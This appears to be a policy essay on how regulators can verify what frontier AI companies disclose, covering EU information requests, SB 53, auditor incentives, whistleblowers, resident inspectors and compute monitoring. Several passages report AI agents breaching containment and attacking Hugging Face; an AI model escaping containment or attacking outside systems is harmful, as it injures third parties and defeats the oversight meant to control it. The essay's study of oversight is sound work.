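An official who suspects that a company has left something out can ask, and is more likely to get a truthful answer if false answers carry a penalty. The European Commission gained the power to impose such penalties on providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. The AI Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers as well as for breaking the underlying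 rules. Lucilla Sioli, the office's director, said in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in Europe in extreme cases.

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI developers in the EU, found the questions not as simple as the title suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

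More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). A Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later mentioned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions concerned whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

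Some developers received no request because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Skipping the request saves work, but an informal conversation is a weaker check than a formal answer that can lead to a fine. The Commission should eventually ask every developer the same questions.

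The office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient, so in October it sent both companies further requests for information about the summer's break-ins. It asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. According to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel's 60 members can also alert the office to a systemic risk on their own initiative, without waiting for a developer to report it.

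Asking for every breach was a good choice because it did not leave OpenAI to decide which breaches were serious enough to report. OpenAI had not filed reports on some of its agents' activities, possibly because it did not consider them "serious incidents". A company can list only the breaches it has found, but a possible fine for an incomplete answer gives it a reason to search its records.

By 6 December, Commission officials were looking into the break-ins but had not opened a formal investigation into either company. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that month that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", a step that comes before a formal investigation, and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as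 "investigating" both companies, and other outlets repeated the word, but the Commission's description is the accurate one. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

The companies may argue that the Commission has no authority over the break-ins, because the AI Act exempts research and some lawyers say the exemption covers testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission will have trouble demanding answers about in-house testing, where many surprising abilities first appear.

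It is too early to judge whether the requests work, because neither the questions nor the replies are public. But they have been slow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and almost five months later officials were still reading the company's answers. Formal questions help establish what a company knew, but an official who needs to stop an attack in progress should phone the company instead.

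### "Trust but verify"

Bommasani and colleagues began from the premise that companies know more about their models than the state does. In 2025 they advised California lawmakers to use this expertise without relying on companies' word, an approach they called "trust but verify". They recommended that developers publish information about their systems, and that whistleblowers and outside evaluators provide a check on it. They also wanted a safe harbour to protect researchers who test a model in good faith from being sued by its developer. They cited consumer products and energy as industries where this mix of company expertise and independent checks had worked.

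The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and others, November 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies the power to verify developers' claims.

So far, the law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. A large developer must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it can lawfully answer that none did. State officials also have no independent way to check the summaries they receive about internal use. According to the Carnegie study, California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

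Starting with disclosure still has some merit, because nobody can verify a claim that a company has never written down. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General can act when a company publishes one. A written claim also gives employees who know it is wrong something specific to contradict.

### Who picks, pays and edits the auditors

An auditor is an outsider who checks whether a company's claims are true and whether it follows its own rules. Auditors can find out that the company never ran a test described in its safety report, that staff switched off a monitor to save money, or that a promised fix was never made. They are less likely to find an ability that nobody at the company knows about, unless they also test the models.

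The White House accord of September 2026 commits six large companies to audits, but the government has no obvious remedy if one of them hires a lenient auditor. The reliability of the audits therefore depends largely on who chooses the auditors, who pays them and who decides what they can publish.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect what they report. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely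 report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

Pollution is much easier to measure than an AI model's abilities, so a second team could quickly expose a false reading. AI auditors have more room for judgement, so their incentives probably matter even more.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company picks and pays the auditor | Easy to set up, and the company cooperates | The auditor wants the company to hire it again |
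| The company picks an auditor that takes no payment | No fee to lose | The auditor still needs the company's goodwill to get in |
| Companies pay into a fund, and the regulator assigns auditors | The auditor has little reason to please the company | The regulator has to know who is competent |
| Government staff do the audit | They can have legal powers to enter and question | Governments struggle to hire the experts |

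The best-known outside reviews so far, by METR at Anthropic and by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, fit the second row. An assigned auditor with a legal right of entry could more easily ask unwelcome questions.

The EU is developing a way to rate evaluators. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and the EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluators. In July, the AI Office presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that evaluators need expertise and should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts at the presentation suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence.

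A strict requirement that evaluators be free from financial influence would disqualify any firm that a developer pays, which could leave very few evaluators. Scoring evaluators on financial independence avoids this problem because a firm that earns 5% of its income from one developer can score higher than a firm that earns 80%. The office could also publish the scores, so that a developer that hired a low-scoring evaluator would have to explain why.

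Companies should be able to keep trade secrets and attack methods out of a published audit, but not unwelcome conclusions. Under a workable rule, the regulator would receive the full version, and the company could black out only certain kinds of detail in the public one. The auditor would also state whether the hidden material would change a reader's conclusions, as METR and Redwood did for OpenAI's redactions.

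### Employees who speak up

Employees can tell regulators what an auditor would not know to ask for, such as an alarming test result that managers left out of a report. Tips, like audits, mainly help regulators find capabilities that a company has concealed, although an engineer's hunch about a model can also point them to something the company does not yet understand.

SB 53 prohibits a developer from punishing employees who warn the authorities, but it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A product engineer who discovers an unexpected capability may therefore have to rely on California's general protections, which are mainly for people who report lawbreaking.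 Lawmakers could fix this by covering all staff and contractors, and by protecting reasonable warnings about any dangerous capability that the company has not disclosed.

Mätzler reports that the EU's AI Office has launched an online tool for whistleblowers, a complaint tool, and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The EU's general whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

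AI company staff have often gone to journalists. In 2024, the press revealed that OpenAI had threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, and OpenAI dropped the terms. Mills's anonymous sources on unreleased models are a more recent example. So people inside these companies notice problems and are willing to talk about them. But an official who reads about a problem in a newspaper can't question the anonymous source or see the documents.

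Financial rewards could bring more whistleblowers to regulators. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. A 30% reward from California's maximum fine of $1 million would be $300,000, which a senior researcher at a leading company may earn in less than a year. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $900 million for a company with $30 billion in revenue, and even a 10% reward would then be $90 million. That is probably far more than necessary and could attract weak or malicious claims, so a reward scheme for AI would need larger fines than California's and a cap on rewards.

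### Inspectors who stay

A company can tidy up before an audit, and the auditors leave when it ends. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids both problems by stationing inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They walk through the plant, attend meetings, read maintenance records and can ask any worker what went wrong overnight.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests similar resident inspectors for AI companies, as well as regular interviews with researchers. An inspector could see which models staff were using that week, how often monitoring software raised an alarm, and whether anyone had postponed a test to meet a deadline. Inspectors would be especially useful for in-house models, which change too fast for quarterly summaries to track.

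None of the AI laws in Europe, California or New York provides for resident inspectors. The closest thing is Amodei's promise to let a team of "embedded evaluators" into Anthropic. Those evaluators may learn as much as an inspector would, but they would be there at the company's invitation.

Resident inspectors can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The leak had gone on for years with inspectors on site. The regulator had also let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection, and its inspector general later concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision. Resident inspectors help only if they know what to look for and their superiors are willing to act.

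### Models that officials have never heard of

Regulators can't inspect a model they don't know exists. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that without better visibility a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model "without government officials even knowing it existed". The institute wants governments to be able to halt AI development, but regulators with much more modest aims need to know about such a model too.

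Officials who discover a training run can still ask to test the model before it spreads, but if they discover the model a year later, they may never know who has it. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a company has deleted every copy.

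Regulators could use records from the companies that own data centres to check a developer's claim that a model fell below a compute threshold, which outsiders otherwise struggle to do. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large sites, and a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks, but the rule would not have covered American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

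However, cloud companies are not fully independent of developers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Google also trains its models in its own data centres, so regulators have no outside provider to ask. Electricity suppliers and chip sellers have fewer ties to developers, but they can show only that a large site is busy, not whether it is training one model or answering millions of customers. Barnett also points out that smuggled chips may leave no sales records.

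People harmed by a model, such as the staff of Hugging Face, are usually more independent of developers than any cloud company is, and California, New York and the EU have ways for them to report. But they learn of a danger only after it has harmed them, and they often don't know whose model caused the harm.

Governments can also measure AI progress themselves. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that governments should regularly measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, so that officials would notice important changes early and rely less on companies for information. An official with several years of results on comparable tests can recognise an unusual jump, even when the developer describes the new model as a routine update.

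Britain's AI Security Institute has the best record of this kind, and planners well beyond Britain have used its estimates of how fast AI's hacking ability doubles. The EU is further behind. It plans to build up its capacity to evaluate AI, especially in cybersecurity, and to have this working by 2027 (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The European Commission intends this capacity to support the AI Office and strengthen outside assessment of models.

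### Staff, pay, computing and clearances

A regulator with every power on this list may still learn little if its staff have no time to use them. In 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The office had grown from 125 staff in late 2025, but it questioned more than 30 companies in August, so the safety unit had little more than one person per company.

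METR's assessment of Anthropic, a thorough check of one main question, took about 28 weeks of one person's work. To do the same at ten companies twice a year, the AI Office would need about 13 full-time staff, almost a third of its safety unit. The office would still have to read incident reports, test models and prepare legal cases.

The office can't easily solve this by hiring, because even its best-paid senior technical staff earn less than their counterparts at Britain's AI Security Institute, let alone at leading AI companies. The EU could set a special pay scale for a few dozen experts without changing what it pays everyone else. Members of the scientific panel also lend their expertise without joining the staff, but they cannot spend months inside a company.

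Running the tests can be cheap. Thesis9 estimated that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attack on a practice network cost $50, and at that price 1,000 attempts would cost $50,000. Deciding whose computers to use is harder. If officials test a model on the developer's servers, the company may be able to see their secret tasks and train the next model on them. If officials use their own servers, they need expensive chips and have to protect a copy of the weights from spies. A compromise is to use sealed machines at the developer's site that only the testers can read, but the testers would need the skill to check the seal.

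People with security clearance also need to review the most worrying findings. A test that shows how a model could help someone make a nerve agent is dangerous to share, and officials may need classified information about real attackers to judge how much the model would help them. In the EU, national authorities vet people for these clearances. In the United States, a top-secret clearance took roughly eight months on average in early 2025. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 in about four months, so regulators need to start the clearance process well before they need the reviewers.

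### What can go wrong with more scrutiny

Sharing a company's secret with regulators adds less to the risk of a leak when many people already know it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year. If 500 employees know it, the chance of a leak that year is about 92%, and telling 20 officials raises it only to 93%. If just ten people know it, telling 20 officials roughly triples the chance, from 5% to 14%. Regulators can therefore ask freely for test results and incident records that many employees have seen, but they should ask for a closely held training method only if they can't understand a danger without it.

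Officials may also grow too close to the companies they watch. Few people understand frontier models, and those who do change jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and contributed to the Carnegie study, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie study, is now at OpenAI, and another contributor, Michael Chen, is at the California office that receives incident reports. The study discloses all of this, and the moves do not show that anyone's advice was biased.

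A ban on such moves would leave regulators with even fewer experts. A better rule would require inspectors to take a paid break of about a year before joining a company they inspected. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one plant, and AI regulators could do the same. Using several kinds of independent sources also helps, because a company would find it harder to win over its inspectors, auditors, cloud provider and the people it has harmed all at once.

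Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Placing two resident inspectors at each of ten companies would cost $6 million a year, assuming $300,000 per inspector including overheads. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry, and an AI regulator could too. A questionnaire that takes three engineers a month would be a much heavier burden for a company of 20 people than for OpenAI, so regulators should send small developers a shorter one unless they have a specific concern about a developer.

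The hardest objection is that the state itself may not be a trustworthy inspector. A government that can enter AI companies and run their most capable models could use those models to break into foreign networks or watch its own citizens. It could also use an inspection to pressure a company into offering its model on better terms. Even a well-meaning government has mixed motives. When Virkkunen presented the EU's plan on AI and cybersecurity, she said that models with strong hacking abilities must be safe and that Europeans must have access to them. Anthropic has offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which also supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. An agency that wants to keep such access may hesitate to criticise the company that provides it.

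Lawmakers can limit this danger by letting inspectors test models but not take them away. The inspectors would work for a civilian agency, separate from the officials who buy AI for the government. The company would keep a sealed record of every request the inspectors made to a model. The company could not read the record, so inspectors could still run secret tests, but a court or parliamentary committee could open it if either side alleged abuse. Inspectors therefore could not quietly use the model to attack someone.
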